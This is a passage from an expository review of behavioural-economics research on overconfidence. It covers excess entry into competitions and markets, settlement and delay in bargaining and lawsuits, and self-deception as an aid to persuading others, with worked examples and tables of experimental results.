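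Camerer and Lovallo call the mistake reference group neglect. Entrants think about their own skill and overlook the skill of the others who chose to compete. Suppose a student knows more about sports than 80% of her university. If everybody plays, she will beat 80% of them. If only the best quarter volunteers, she will beat just 20% of the other players, so she can badly overestimate her chances even if she judges her own knowledge correctly.

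This result is less secure than its fame suggests. Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions had only male participants. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women, and found only very weak evidence that profits were lower in the skill rounds. Fewer people entered when they knew in advance that skill would matter, because the women did worse on the sports quiz than the men and entered less often. Danková and Servátka consider the women's choice rational, and it means the women took into account who else had volunteered. In a second experiment, which replaced the quiz with adding numbers, they found no effect of skill or of volunteering on entry.

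Players in the same session affect each other's results, so eight sessions provide little independent evidence, and a replication of that size could miss a moderate effect. The original study has the same limitation. It is probably safest to treat reference group neglect as something some groups show on some tasks.

### Liking a contest or expecting to win it

People may also prefer skill contests for reasons unrelated to their chances of winning. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people seek out uncertain bets on things they feel competent at, and that overconfidence as such plays no role. They report an experiment that confirms this, although it also finds reference group neglect. In Protte's bonus vote, described earlier, attitudes to risk did not significantly influence who chose the test, but many of those who chose it wanted control over the outcome. Danková and Servátka cite work by Muriel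 Niederle and Lise Vesterlund in which women chose to compete less often than men who performed no better, even after allowing for differences in confidence. A later study with a seemingly identical design did not find this. Comparing skill rounds with chance rounds can't separate such preferences from a false belief about one's chances.

One solution is to make every option a skill contest. Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz, each with ten questions. Participants then chose which quiz to compete on. In every group of 40, one contest had a prize of $90 and the other $45. The lowest-ranked entrant in a contest got one lottery ticket for its prize, the next lowest got two, and so on. If people had divided themselves sensibly between the contests, about two thirds would have chosen the one with the larger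 prize.

Instead, about two thirds of participants chose the easy quiz. The share was 70% when it carried the large prize and 64% when it carried the small one.

| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.96 | 3.61 |
| Average estimate of own score | 5.86 | 4.60 |
| Average overplacement, in points | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| People who chose to compete on it | 107 | 53 |
| Expected winnings per entrant | $2.52 | $5.09 |

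Of the 107 people in the easy contest, 74 would have had better prospects in the hard one. Choosing the wrong contest cost those 74 an average of $2.41 each. Participants typically underestimated their own scores on the easy quiz, but they thought the others had done even worse.

In a second experiment with 160 new participants, people could also decline both contests and take a 10% chance of $15. Only 15% did so, while 64% chose the easy quiz and 21% the hard one. People's beliefs about how they ranked against others helped predict which contest they entered, but their estimates of their own scores did not. Of the 103 people who entered the easy quiz, 81 again chose the wrong contest, giving up an average of $3.82. Entering a contest was less of a mistake than choosing the easy one. Even when the easy quiz had the small prize, its average entrant could expect about $1.80, compared with $1.50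 for staying out.

### Was the false belief to blame?

Cain and colleagues conclude that people enter where they overplace themselves. That is plausible, but the average error in the first experiment was less than a third of a quiz question. Participants also expected the easy contest to be more crowded. Cain and colleagues used each person's own estimates of scores and entry to calculate what that person should have expected to win in each contest. Only 46% had chosen the contest with the higher expected winnings, which is no better than chance.

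Much of the loss therefore seems to come from people competing where they thought they ranked higher, while paying little attention to the prize or the number of rivals. The individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model similarly ignore the size of the prize. A more accurate view of their own rank would help, but people should still avoid a contest with half the prize and twice the competition, even if they rank slightly higher in it.

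Thinking about rivals beforehand made no difference either. Half of the participants in the second experiment estimated everyone's scores and choices before choosing, and 65% of them still picked the easy quiz, compared with 64% of the others. Cain and colleagues infer that people do consider the competition but underestimate it. These estimates don't quite test Camerer and Lovallo's idea, because they covered all 39 other participants and not how good the rivals in each contest would be. That distinction would hardly have mattered here, because the people who chose the easy contest averaged 7.4 points on the easy quiz, compared with 7.3 for all participants, and the problem was that too many people chose it.

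Experience may not correct the problem quickly. Cain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Moore and Cain in which people kept crowding into easy contests through twelve rounds, even with full feedback. Few founders start that many companies, so most have fewer chances to learn.

### What real firms add

If people behave like this outside the laboratory, industries that look easy should attract the most newcomers. Cain and colleagues asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to run a business in each of 118 industries, and compared the answers with American records of new firms. More firms started in the industries that people found easy, even after allowing for perceived barriers to entry. Grocery businesses had 911 new firms a year for every 10,000 existing ones, while non-metallic mining had 228. But a high rate of entry isn't necessarily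 excessive, and an industry may look easy because many people enter it.

Failures can also be common without any overconfidence. In Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia's model in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, fallible judgement produces excess entry even if all potential founders are underconfident. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 people have a business idea that would succeed. Ten of the 20 recognise this, and eight of the other 80 wrongly believe their own idea would succeed. Only 18 people expect to succeed when 20 would, so the group as a whole is underconfident. Yet if those 18 start businesses, eight fail. The entrants also look more confident than everybody else, because their confidence led them to enter.

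*Entrepreneurial overconfidence and firm survival* even finds an advantage in overconfidence. This analysis of American firms founded in 2004 counted founders as overconfident if they claimed a competitive advantage although their firm's return on assets was below their industry's median. These firms were less likely to fail. But their survival may only mean that their founders put up with poor returns for longer, which could be an absolute disadvantage if they had better uses for their money and time.

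Overconfidence may help founders who also overreact to news. WashU's *Don’t always credit/blame innovator behavior* describes a computer model of entry and exit in which the two faults together give nearly optimal results. Presumably, a founder who takes one bad month too seriously is less likely to quit a good business if she started out too hopeful. Overconfidence would then be another compensating error, and it would not help founders who read the news correctly.

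### Who gains when too many people try

The laboratory games have no customers. In Camerer and Lovallo's market, players lose money when too many enter, and the experimenters keep it. In Cain and colleagues' contests, the prizes don't depend on how many people enter each contest, so the few who choose the hard contest gain what the crowd in the easy one loses.

In a real market, customers usually gain from competition. Cain and colleagues note that prices rise if too few firms enter, and that firms waste money on fixed costs if too many do. Suppose that ten founders each spend $100,000 on a different invention, with a 10% chance of success. A successful invention earns its founder $600,000 and is worth $900,000 more to customers than they pay for it. Each founder should expect to lose $40,000, so nobody who had accurate beliefs and cared only about profit would try. If they all think they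 have a 20% chance, they try. On average, the founders lose a total of $400,000 and customers gain $900,000, so society is $500,000 better off.

This depends on the ten inventions being different. If all ten founders build the same thing for the same customers, each additional company adds to the total cost but brings little extra benefit. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, for example, telecoms companies laid more fibre-optic cable than demand justified.

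*On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2001) describes a benefit of overconfidence that doesn't require the founder to succeed. Suppose people decide one after another whether to open a shop in a new district, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier people chose. The first two have discouraging evidence and stay out, and everyone can infer why. The third has encouraging evidence, but the first two people's evidence outweighs it, so she puts the chance that the district is good at 30%. If she stays out, everyone after her will too, whatever their own evidence, so their choices will reveal nothing about that evidence.

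Suppose that she wrongly believes her evidence is right 95% of the time. She then puts the chance at 78% and opens a shop. She will probably lose money, since the true chance is still 30%. But anyone who knows she is overconfident can tell that her evidence was encouraging. If the fourth person's evidence is encouraging too, there are now two pieces on each side and the chance is even. One more encouraging piece would make opening the better choice. Her mistake has given the others information that a sensible person would have hidden by following the herd.

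Overconfident people in Bernardo and Welch's model make more mistakes and die more often, so they are at an absolute disadvantage, but their group benefits. The best proportion of them depends on the group's size, their degree of overconfidence and the accuracy of private information. In a larger group, each failure can inform more people, but beyond some point the harm from further failures outweighs the value of the information. The trait can persist because groups that include such people do better. Strictly speaking, their error is overprecision, which means trusting their own evidence too much, and people who make it need not think they cook better than the competition.

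The argument applies best to untried ideas, because people learn something new when one fails. They learn very little from another burger bar on a street full of them. If Cain and colleagues are right, overplacement mostly draws people into markets like the burger bar's, which look easy because everyone knows how they work, and leaves difficult markets with too few entrants.

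## Bargaining over a shared sum

Overconfident negotiators risk an impasse, in which they fail to reach an agreement that could have benefited both sides. Lawsuits, strikes and, on the view discussed earlier, wars can start this way. But slight overconfidence can also help, because a negotiator who thinks highly of her position may get better terms from the other side.

### When litigants can settle

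Suppose a plaintiff sues a defendant for a sum *J*. She thinks she will win with probability *p_P*, while he puts her chance at *p_D*. A trial would cost her *C_P* and him *C_D*. If both care only about their average payoff, she won't settle for less than *p_P J* − *C_P*, which is what she expects to take home from a trial. He won't pay more than *p_D J* + *C_D*, which is what he expects a trial to cost him. A sum that satisfies both exists only if

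(*p_P* − *p_D*)*J* ≤ *C_P* + *C_D*.

The two sides in a lawsuit can settle if the gap between their forecasts of the plaintiff's chance of winning, multiplied by the sum at stake, is no larger than the costs they would save by staying out of court. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) traces models of this kind to work from the 1970s and early 1980s.

Suppose the claim is for $100,000, each side's costs are $10,000, and the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 50%. The defendant estimates that chance correctly, so he will pay up to $60,000 to settle. The table shows how the plaintiff does with different beliefs about her chance if the two always settle halfway between the least she will accept and the most he will pay.

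| Plaintiff's belief | Least she accepts | Outcome | Her average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $25,000 | Settlement | $42,500 |
| 50% (accurate) | $40,000 | Settlement | $50,000 |
| 65% | $55,000 | Settlement | $57,500 |
| 70% | $60,000 | Settlement | $60,000 |
| 75% | $65,000 | Trial | $40,000 |

A plaintiff who overrates her chances gains $500 for each percentage point of error, up to 20 points. Beyond that, the case goes to trial, and she gets $10,000 less than an accurate plaintiff would. The trial costs the defendant $60,000 on average, $10,000 more than he would pay an accurate plaintiff. The most profitable error is therefore the largest one that still allows a settlement, and even a slightly larger one sends the case to court.

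Whatever the verdict, both sides would have been better off settling for the amount awarded, whether $100,000 or nothing, and saving the legal costs. They go to court only because they disagree about how likely the plaintiff is to win. The larger the claim is compared with the costs, the less disagreement it takes to prevent a settlement. If she sued for $1 million and the costs stayed the same, a gap of more than 2 percentage points between their estimates would rule out a settlement.

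The court's rule for awarding damages also affects whether the two sides settle. Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to find the defendant 60% responsible for an accident, and the defendant expects 40%. If the judge awards full damages whenever the figure is above half, she expects to get $100,000 and he expects to pay nothing. If the judge awards damages in proportion to responsibility, she expects $60,000 and he expects to pay $40,000, and those expectations are just close enough for a settlement. Yildiz describes work by Andreoni and Madoff, who found in theory and in an experiment that winner-take-all rules magnify the effect of optimism in this way.

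Some optimistic litigants compromise by going to court under a contract that limits how much either side can lose. The defendant agrees to pay a large sum if he loses and a small one if he wins, so each side can bet on the verdict without risking an extreme award.

Parties settle more often when an arbitrator must choose one of their two final offers than when the arbitrator can choose any sum. Farber and Bazerman argued in 1989 that optimism alone cannot explain the difference.

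### An inflated belief as a commitment

The plaintiff who believes in a 65% chance does well because the defendant knows she would rather go to court than accept less than $55,000. A plaintiff with accurate beliefs could also ask for $57,500, but the defendant would know that she would be better off accepting $50,000 than going to court. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that negotiators can gain from being unable to give way, and a sincere false belief can keep them from giving way.

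As in Gannon and Zhang's model of fighting, the advantage disappears if the other side doesn't know what she believes. Suppose the defendant assumes she judges her case accurately and makes a final offer of $50,000. She expects $55,000 from a trial, so she refuses and ends up with $40,000 on average. Telling him how confident she is may not help, because a bluffing plaintiff would say the same thing.

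Inflated beliefs don't help when both sides have them, either. If she puts her chance of winning at 60% and he puts her chance at 40%, the only settlement both accept is $50,000, the same as if both had been accurate. If each is off by 12 points instead of 10, they go to court and each ends up $10,000 worse off than with that settlement. Either could have gained $6,000 from the same 12-point error against an accurate opponent.

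Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove a much more general result for games in which players can adjust their actions by small amounts and can see each other's biases. In almost every such game, and for almost every kind of bias, some degree of the bias makes a player better off. A small bias moves her only slightly away from her best action, which barely lowers her payoff. But it also changes how others respond to her, which has a larger effect on her payoff.

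Suppose a promoter wants to book two singers, Nora and Olga, for a joint concert. The most he will pay for both is equally likely to be any amount up to €120,000. Each singer names a fee without knowing his limit, and if the two fees add up to more than his limit, there is no concert. Suppose also that Nora overrates her fame and thinks his limit could be as high as €132,000. The table shows what happens when each singer names the best fee given her own belief about the limit and the fee she expects from the other.

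| | Nora's fee | Olga's fee | Chance of a concert | Nora's average earnings | Olga's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | €40,000 | €40,000 | 33% | €13,333 | €13,333 |
| Nora overrates herself, Olga knows | €48,000 | €36,000 | 30% | €14,400 | €10,800 |
| Nora overrates herself, Olga doesn't know | €46,000 | €40,000 | 28% | €13,033 | €11,333 |
| Both overrate themselves, and both know | €44,000 | €44,000 | 27% | €11,733 | €11,733 |

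Nora's overestimate of herself costs her €300 on its own. But if Olga knows about it, she lowers her own fee so that the concert still happens, and Nora ends up about €1,070 better off. If both singers overrate themselves, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as overconfident rivals competing for a prize, and both earn less than they would if they judged themselves accurately.

The theorem covers biases in either direction, and in some games a player gains by underrating herself. The main results assume that rivals see the bias perfectly, though Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which a bias survives when rivals see it with some error. They note that, by the same logic, a player can gain by letting someone with different aims play for her. A client might therefore benefit from using a lawyer or a language model that rates her case more highly than she does.

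### Waiting for the balance of power to shift

Many negotiations have no judge to end them, and optimists in these negotiations overrate their own future bargaining power. A union may expect public opinion to turn in its favour, while the employer expects the strikers to run out of money. Yildiz uses a model in which two people divide a dollar. In each round, one of them is picked at random to make an offer. If the other person refuses it, the dollar shrinks and a new round begins. The proposer has an advantage because he can keep everything beyond the minimum the other person would accept. The two are optimistic if their estimates of their own chances of making an offer add up to more than 100%.

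Suppose the dollar loses 10% of its value each round, and each person thinks he has an 80% chance of making the final offer before a deadline. Whoever makes it can take everything, since the other would otherwise get nothing. One round before the end, each person therefore expects 72 cents from waiting. No division of a dollar gives both 72 cents, so they wait. Four rounds before the end, each still expects 52 cents from waiting, so if they start there, only 66 cents are left by the time they agree. Yildiz and Alp Simsek offer this as an explanation of the deadline effect, the tendency of negotiators to settle at the last minute.

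Now suppose that five rounds remain. Each person expects only 47 cents from waiting, or 94 cents between them, so they can agree at once. The proposer gets only the remaining 6 cents on top of his 47, so it no longer matters much that each person overrates his chance of being the proposer. They can also agree at once if the deadline is further away. Yildiz proves that two people who stay optimistic for long enough, and who learn nothing along the way, always agree immediately unless the end is near. With three or more people, lasting optimism can cause delays, but the loss from these delays shrinks toward zero as offers become more frequent.

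Longer delays occur when people expect to learn who has more bargaining power. Each optimist then expects the other to see evidence that he is right and accept his terms. Suppose each of two people starts out believing he will make 80% of the offers. Each holds this belief as firmly as if he had already watched ten rounds, and revises it as he sees who makes the offers. If the dollar loses 1% of its value per round and there is no deadline, they wait for eleven rounds and lose about a tenth of it. Their disagreement shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, until persuading the other person is no longer worth the wait. In this model, such delays can destroy up to about 17% of the sum.

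Both people know from the start when they will settle, but they can't settle earlier because each expects better terms at that time. This distinguishes optimism from private information, which in the usual models makes delay possible but not certain.

Watanabe fitted a related model to malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999. According to Yildiz, he estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning in court at 96% on average, while defendants put it at 30%. The true figure was about 50%. The model gave an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, fairly close to the actual 7.4. But Watanabe inferred these beliefs from how the cases went rather than by asking the litigants, so the estimates depend on the model's assumption that the delays were caused by optimism and not by, say, hidden information about the injury.

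A very firm belief can even prevent a delay. Thanassoulis studied a seller and a buyer who disagree about whether a second buyer exists. As time passes and no second buyer appears, both become more doubtful. If the seller starts out moderately optimistic, the buyer has a reason to wait until she changes her mind. If she is almost certain, she will learn so slowly that the buyer may give in instead of waiting. In the lawsuit, by contrast, the plaintiff's overconfidence led to a trial because the defendant could leave the decision to a judge.

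### Two readings of the same file

Litigants may disagree only because they know different things. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews an experiment that ruled this out. Pairs of participants negotiated over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from the driver of a car. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from an actual Texas case, and each knew that the other had read them. Before negotiating, they guessed what the judge had awarded and wrote down what they considered a fair settlement. If a pair failed to settle, the judge's award applied and they also paid legal costs.

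When participants learned their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same evidence and incentives, so the difference probably comes from how people read the file once they had a side. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate information selectively, and report that debiasing negotiators can reduce impasses.

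Telling people to be objective doesn't seem to stop them from favouring their own side. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which participants investigated a cheating case for either a university or a student. They favoured the side they worked for, even though the researchers had told them to be objective. Legal training doesn't remove the bias either. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found both lawyers and law students overconfident, on average, when they represent a client.

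The bias also appears in disputes over pay. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that strikes in a simulated labour dispute lasted longer when the two sides had more biased ideas of a fair outcome. This link between bias and strike length is a correlation, but it fits the tort experiment. Background information about the dispute made the bias worse. In a field study of salary negotiations in Pennsylvania, Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague found a similar bias among the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards.

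Yildiz adds that people seem to expect such biases in others and adjust to them, but don't recognise them in themselves. This should favour the commitment effect, since a rival may adjust to an inflated view that its holder won't correct. Failing to recognise one's own bias can also make negotiations fail. *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining* analyses ultimatum bargaining, in which one person makes a single offer and both get nothing if the other refuses. In this model, offers fail because proposers don't realise that their own idea of fairness is biased.

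### A prize that shrinks during the argument

These experiments show that inflated beliefs can destroy value, but a negotiator may still gain if the other side bears most of the loss. Soldà, Ke and colleagues tested this in *Absolute Versus Relative Success* (2021), using a game adapted from the television show "Divided". They recruited 298 participants in France, mostly students, and paired people of similar ability. Partners answered 30 general-knowledge questions separately and earned a joint prize. They then had to agree who would get 70% of it and who would get 30%. If both claimed the larger share, they could argue by chat for three minutes. After that, the prize shrank to nothing within 30 seconds unless one of them gave way.

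Before the bargaining, each player saw a coloured ball. A green ball suggested that she had outperformed her partner, and a red ball suggested that she had not. The colour was right 75% of the time. Because the colour depended partly on luck, the researchers could separate the effect of confidence from that of skill. The table shows the average results.

| Player's feedback | Partner's feedback | Player's share of the original prize | Player's share of what was left |
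|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 27% | 50% |
| Good | Bad | 44% | 55% |
| Bad | Good | 36% | 45% |
| Bad | Bad | 39% | 50% |

Good feedback gained a player about 5% of the original prize if her partner had received bad feedback, but cost her about 9% if her partner had also received good feedback. By these averages, confidence pays only if fewer than about 37% of potential partners are confident. Pairs in which both players had received good feedback lost 46% of their prize on average, compared with about 20% for other pairs. The 46% figure is rather uncertain because it comes from only 23 pairs.

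Players who received good feedback never did worse than their partners. Soldà and colleagues argue that this is why overconfidence is so common, since people care about their rank and evolution can favour relative success even when it lowers absolute payoffs. Their argument holds if a partner is the only rival who matters. But in a larger population, two confident players who receive 27% each fall behind almost everybody else, so imitation and natural selection should favour confident people only if they are rare.

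Players were not allowed to reveal the colour of their ball, but their confidence showed in their messages. More confident players more often wrote that they deserved the larger share or would not back down. Raters judged such messages more confident, although the raters did not agree closely with each other. A third of all pairs settled just as the prize began to shrink, much as the theory of the deadline effect suggests, and 15% never settled.

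A player who saw a green ball had good reason to think she did better, so her belief was not necessarily mistaken. The experiment therefore measures the effect of confidence in a negotiation, whether or not that confidence is justified. Soldà and colleagues acknowledge that the game also made conflict more likely than it often is outside the laboratory. Players couldn't share the prize equally, and any delay beyond the three minutes cost them money.

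### Who contributed more?

Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, let players divide their earnings however they liked. Half of their 190 participants in Lausanne took an easy quiz and half a hard one. As in the overplacement research described earlier, participants tended to rank themselves too high after the easy quiz and too low after the hard one. The researchers then paired them. Each pair received 39 Swiss francs if its average rank was good and 20 if it was not. The players learned which of them had done better and had ten minutes to agree on a division, with both getting nothing if they failed.

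| Quiz | Sum to divide | Pairs | Pairs that failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 francs | 25 | 28% |
| Easy | 39 francs | 22 | 0% |
| Hard | 20 francs | 20 | 5% |
| Hard | 39 francs | 28 | 4% |

Overall, 15% of the pairs who took the easy quiz failed to agree, compared with 4% of those who took the hard one. This is weak evidence that overconfidence causes impasses. The difference is only marginally significant, and it depends on seven pairs who failed to agree, all of whom had taken the easy quiz and had 20 francs to divide.

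Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for those seven. Before bargaining, each player said what share would be fair for her. After the easy quiz, partners' fair shares added up to about 116% of the money, whether they had 20 or 39 francs to divide (the figure was 108% after the hard quiz). Partners with 39 francs made large concessions, and most pairs settled on an equal split, while those with 20 conceded much less.

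Players overrated themselves relative to their partners by about two ranks in both cases, which suggests that they did not blame their partners for a poor joint result. Perhaps it was easier to walk away from 20 francs than from 39.

A person can claim too much because she overrates her own work or underrates her partner's. In *Overestimate yourself or underestimate others?*, Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud (2020) separated the two errors. In each round, their 234 participants in Paris made five judgements about whether one striped pattern was rotated clockwise from another. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 75% right. Each participant shared the output with a computer that performed at the same level and copied the claims of earlier human players.

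Each pair of participants learned how many correct answers they had produced together, but not how many each had contributed. Each participant then claimed a percentage of the shared sum. If the claims added up to more than 100%, an imaginary court paid each participant for their true output minus a fee of 50 points, about 13% of what an average player produced.

On average, participants thought they had produced a little over 54% of the output, when they had produced about 50%. They overestimated their own accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and underestimated the computer's by 2.9. Their claims led to disagreement in 51% of rounds. Unbiased players who chose their claims to earn as much as possible would have disagreed in 31%, because nobody could be certain of their own score. But unbiased players who claimed what they thought they had produced would have disagreed in 59%, so an accurate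 view of one's contribution is not enough to prevent conflict if one insists on being paid for all of it.

Participants disagreed about 1% more often for each extra percentage point of overconfidence, and about 0.6% more often for each point by which they underrated the other side. If these relationships are causal, removing both biases would reduce disagreement from 51% to about 47%, leaving most of the gap to 31% unexplained. The biases may matter more than this suggests, since errors in measuring them would hide part of their effect, but the way people turned their beliefs into claims probably mattered too.

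Halfway through, the researchers asked participants about their own past behaviour and then showed them the correct answers. On average, participants thought they had contributed 61% of the output. Feedback on their contributions alone did not significantly reduce disagreement compared with a control group. But when participants also learned how often their claims had exceeded their contributions and how often their confidence had exceeded their performance, disagreement fell by 8 percentage points more than in the control group. More accurate confidence in their own answers doesn't explain the difference, because it improved in the control group too. Cavalan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to participants thinking better of the other side.

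## Persuading others and gaining status

A negotiator who overestimates her case can gain from it even if the other side thinks she is wrong, as long as they expect her to hold out. A job applicant, however, usually needs the interviewer to share her high opinion of herself. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others, and he developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in 2011.

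*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways self-deception could help people persuade others. Liars have to keep both the truth and their story in mind, which takes effort. That effort may also show, for instance when they are slow to come up with arguments. People who believe their own exaggerations avoid both problems.

Overestimating oneself works as a strategy for persuading others only if having someone to persuade raises people's opinion of themselves, the higher opinion makes them more convincing, and the benefits of convincing others outweigh the harm done by the false belief. Experiments provide reasonable support for the first two conditions. They provide less evidence about whether the benefits outweigh the harm in the long run, because most of them end before the audience discovers the truth.

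### How an audience changes self-belief

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people in Munich a test of 15 visual puzzles and ranked them within groups of four. The researchers told half the test-takers that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, who would play employers, that they had done well. The other half did not know this yet. All 288 then privately estimated their chance of having finished in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers.

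Half of the participants must finish in the top two, so accurate estimates of their own chances would average 50%. Those with nobody to persuade averaged 57.8%, and those who expected an interview averaged 62.0%. This difference is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if one person in the first group, who put the chance at 5%, is excluded. But a repetition with 400 new participants produced a larger gap, 60.8% compared with 54.4%.

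Soldà and colleagues had 600 Americans answer 30 general-knowledge questions online. Half of them first wrote a short essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then estimated their scores. The other half estimated first. Both groups earned money for accurate estimates. Those who wrote first estimated their scores 0.65 questions higher on average, although the two groups' actual scores were almost the same.

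Oddly, this made their score estimates more accurate. Both groups underestimated their scores on average, those who wrote first by 0.6 questions and the others by 1.4. Both also overrated their rank, those who wrote first by 23 percentage points and the others by 19. In a laboratory repetition with 100 Australian students, those who wrote first overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions, while the others underestimated theirs by 1.6.

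These participants gave their estimates after writing, so the reasons they had just listed for being good at quizzes may have persuaded them. In Munich, participants stated their beliefs before saying anything to anyone, so expecting to persuade people seems to be enough to inflate their self-image.

Some of the quiz players could pick ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Online, players about to write the essay had been right on 80% of the questions they picked, compared with 67% for players about to estimate their scores. Soldà and colleagues interpret this as a biased search for good news. But the online essay writers picked an almost perfectly representative set of questions, while the score estimators picked unusually hard ones, presumably because there is little point in checking an answer you are sure of. The essay writers favored questions they had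 answered correctly only in the laboratory, where they did 12 percentage points better on the questions they picked than on the whole test.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

Experienced persuaders might be less likely to deceive themselves. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, just before they spoke. The organisers of these competitions randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion, then give them 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters on the motion to regret the EU's freedom of movement, for example, estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British survey respondents saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area.

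On average, debaters rated a fact that helped their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms, where different people argued the same motion. Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly reduce either gap. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts, but just as biased about their side's chances.

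These debaters overrated their case rather than themselves, so they resemble the litigants in the bargaining experiments more than they resemble job applicants. Still, the effects are similar in size. Schwardmann and colleagues put the results of several studies on a common scale. If answers follow a bell curve, an audience moves the average person from the 50th percentile of self-belief to about the 62nd in the Munich experiments and to the 54th in the online quiz. Being assigned a side moves the debaters by about 10 percentiles.

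Debaters also thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this one-sided preparation accounts for 14% of the gap over facts and 44% of the gap in confidence. This suggests a less strategic explanation than Trivers and von Hippel's. On this account, people look for arguments because they need them, then fail to allow for how one-sided their search was. Self-deception would then be a by-product of preparing to persuade, though it might still make people more convincing. Schwardmann and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

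### Does believing it help?

As in the bargaining game with the shrinking prize, each contestant in Munich first saw a coloured ball that correctly indicated 75% of the time whether they had finished in the top two. They then sat opposite four employers in turn and said a single sentence stating the probability that they had done so. The employers had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language, and could earn money by estimating the probability accurately themselves.

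Employers gave estimates about 6 percentage points higher to contestants who had seen the favourable colour than to equally successful contestants who had not. Among contestants who had seen the same colour, those who had finished in the top two did not get clearly higher estimates than the rest. Schwardmann and van der Weele calculate that each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.3 points. At that rate, the 4 to 6 points of confidence that contestants gained from the prospect of an interview would raise the estimate by only one or two points.

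Among contestants who stated the same number, those who were privately more confident still received higher estimates, by 0.29 points for each additional percentage point of private confidence. Something in their voice or manner apparently revealed this confidence. This supports the claim that sincere belief has an effect that bluffing does not, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison between colours because the contestants chose which number to state.

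In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute course in spotting liars. Nearly all the balls in these sessions happened to show the right colour, which made it hard to separate confidence from performance, and the researchers draw no conclusion from the results. Taken at face value, the results suggest that confidence stopped helping after the course and that employers recognised who had done well.

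People's confidence shows less in their essays than in their faces. In the online quiz, reviewers guessed on average that people who wrote their essays before estimating their scores had 22.4 correct answers, and that people who wrote afterwards had 21.8. Soldà and colleagues attribute the difference to confidence. They calculate that, among players who chose their own feedback, each extra question a writer believed she had answered correctly raised the reviewers' guess by 0.6. This calculation assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only through confidence, but people who had just tried to estimate their scores honestly may have felt awkward about boasting.

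Judges gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose initial beliefs matched the side they had to argue, though this result is only marginally significant.

### What a convinced audience is worth

The Munich prize depended on rank. A contestant won €15 if the employer rated him among the best two of four, so any money he gained by seeming more confident came from another contestant. If all four had become more confident to the same degree, none would have gained.

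The online essay writers earned $1 if the reviewers' guesses ranked them in the top half and $2 if the guesses ranked them in the top tenth. If the guesses follow a bell curve, the 0.55 questions gained by writing first would raise a writer's average earnings from 60 to about 67 cents, as long as her competitors did not also write first.

In the debating study, adjudicators, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions as the debaters. They had a 69% chance of winning the prize for accuracy, compared with 65% or 66% for the debaters. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that self-persuasion cost a debater about €0.19 when the prize was €5 and €2 when it was €50. These estimates may be too high, since the adjudicators may have known more than the debaters.

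The debaters' beliefs did not clearly become more accurate when the prize for accuracy rose tenfold. If self-deception were a finely tuned strategy, people would do less of it when mistakes had worse consequences. A founder who comes to believe her own sales pitch may persuade an investor, but she may also put her own savings into the company.

### Scaring off a rival, or luring one in

Sometimes the person to convince is a competitor. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, had 464 people in Amsterdam solve puzzles in groups of four and state their chance of finishing in the top two. Participants earned more for accurate statements. In some versions, a rival then saw the statement and decided whether to enter a contest over who had the higher score. The table shows what the player who made the statement and the rival earned from the contest.

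| Version | Rival stays out | Rival enters and loses | Rival enters and wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Player €10, rival €5.50 | Player €10, rival €0 | Player €0, rival €10 |
| Luring | Player €10, rival €5.50 | Player €25, rival €0 | Player €15, rival €10 |

The player wants to keep the rival out in the deterrence version, but in the luring version she wants him to enter, because she then earns more even if she loses. She should therefore seem worse than she is, as a pool hustler does.

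Men stated about 10 percentage points more confidence in the deterrence version than when nobody would see their statement, while women did not raise theirs. In the luring version, both lowered their stated confidence by about 15 points. Rivals mostly took the statements at face value. In the deterrence version, of the 25 rivals who were at least as confident as the player, 23 entered, compared with only 4 of the 23 who were less confident. But deterrence only works on rivals with a good alternative. When staying out paid €3.50 instead of €5.50, 28 of 30 rivals entered.

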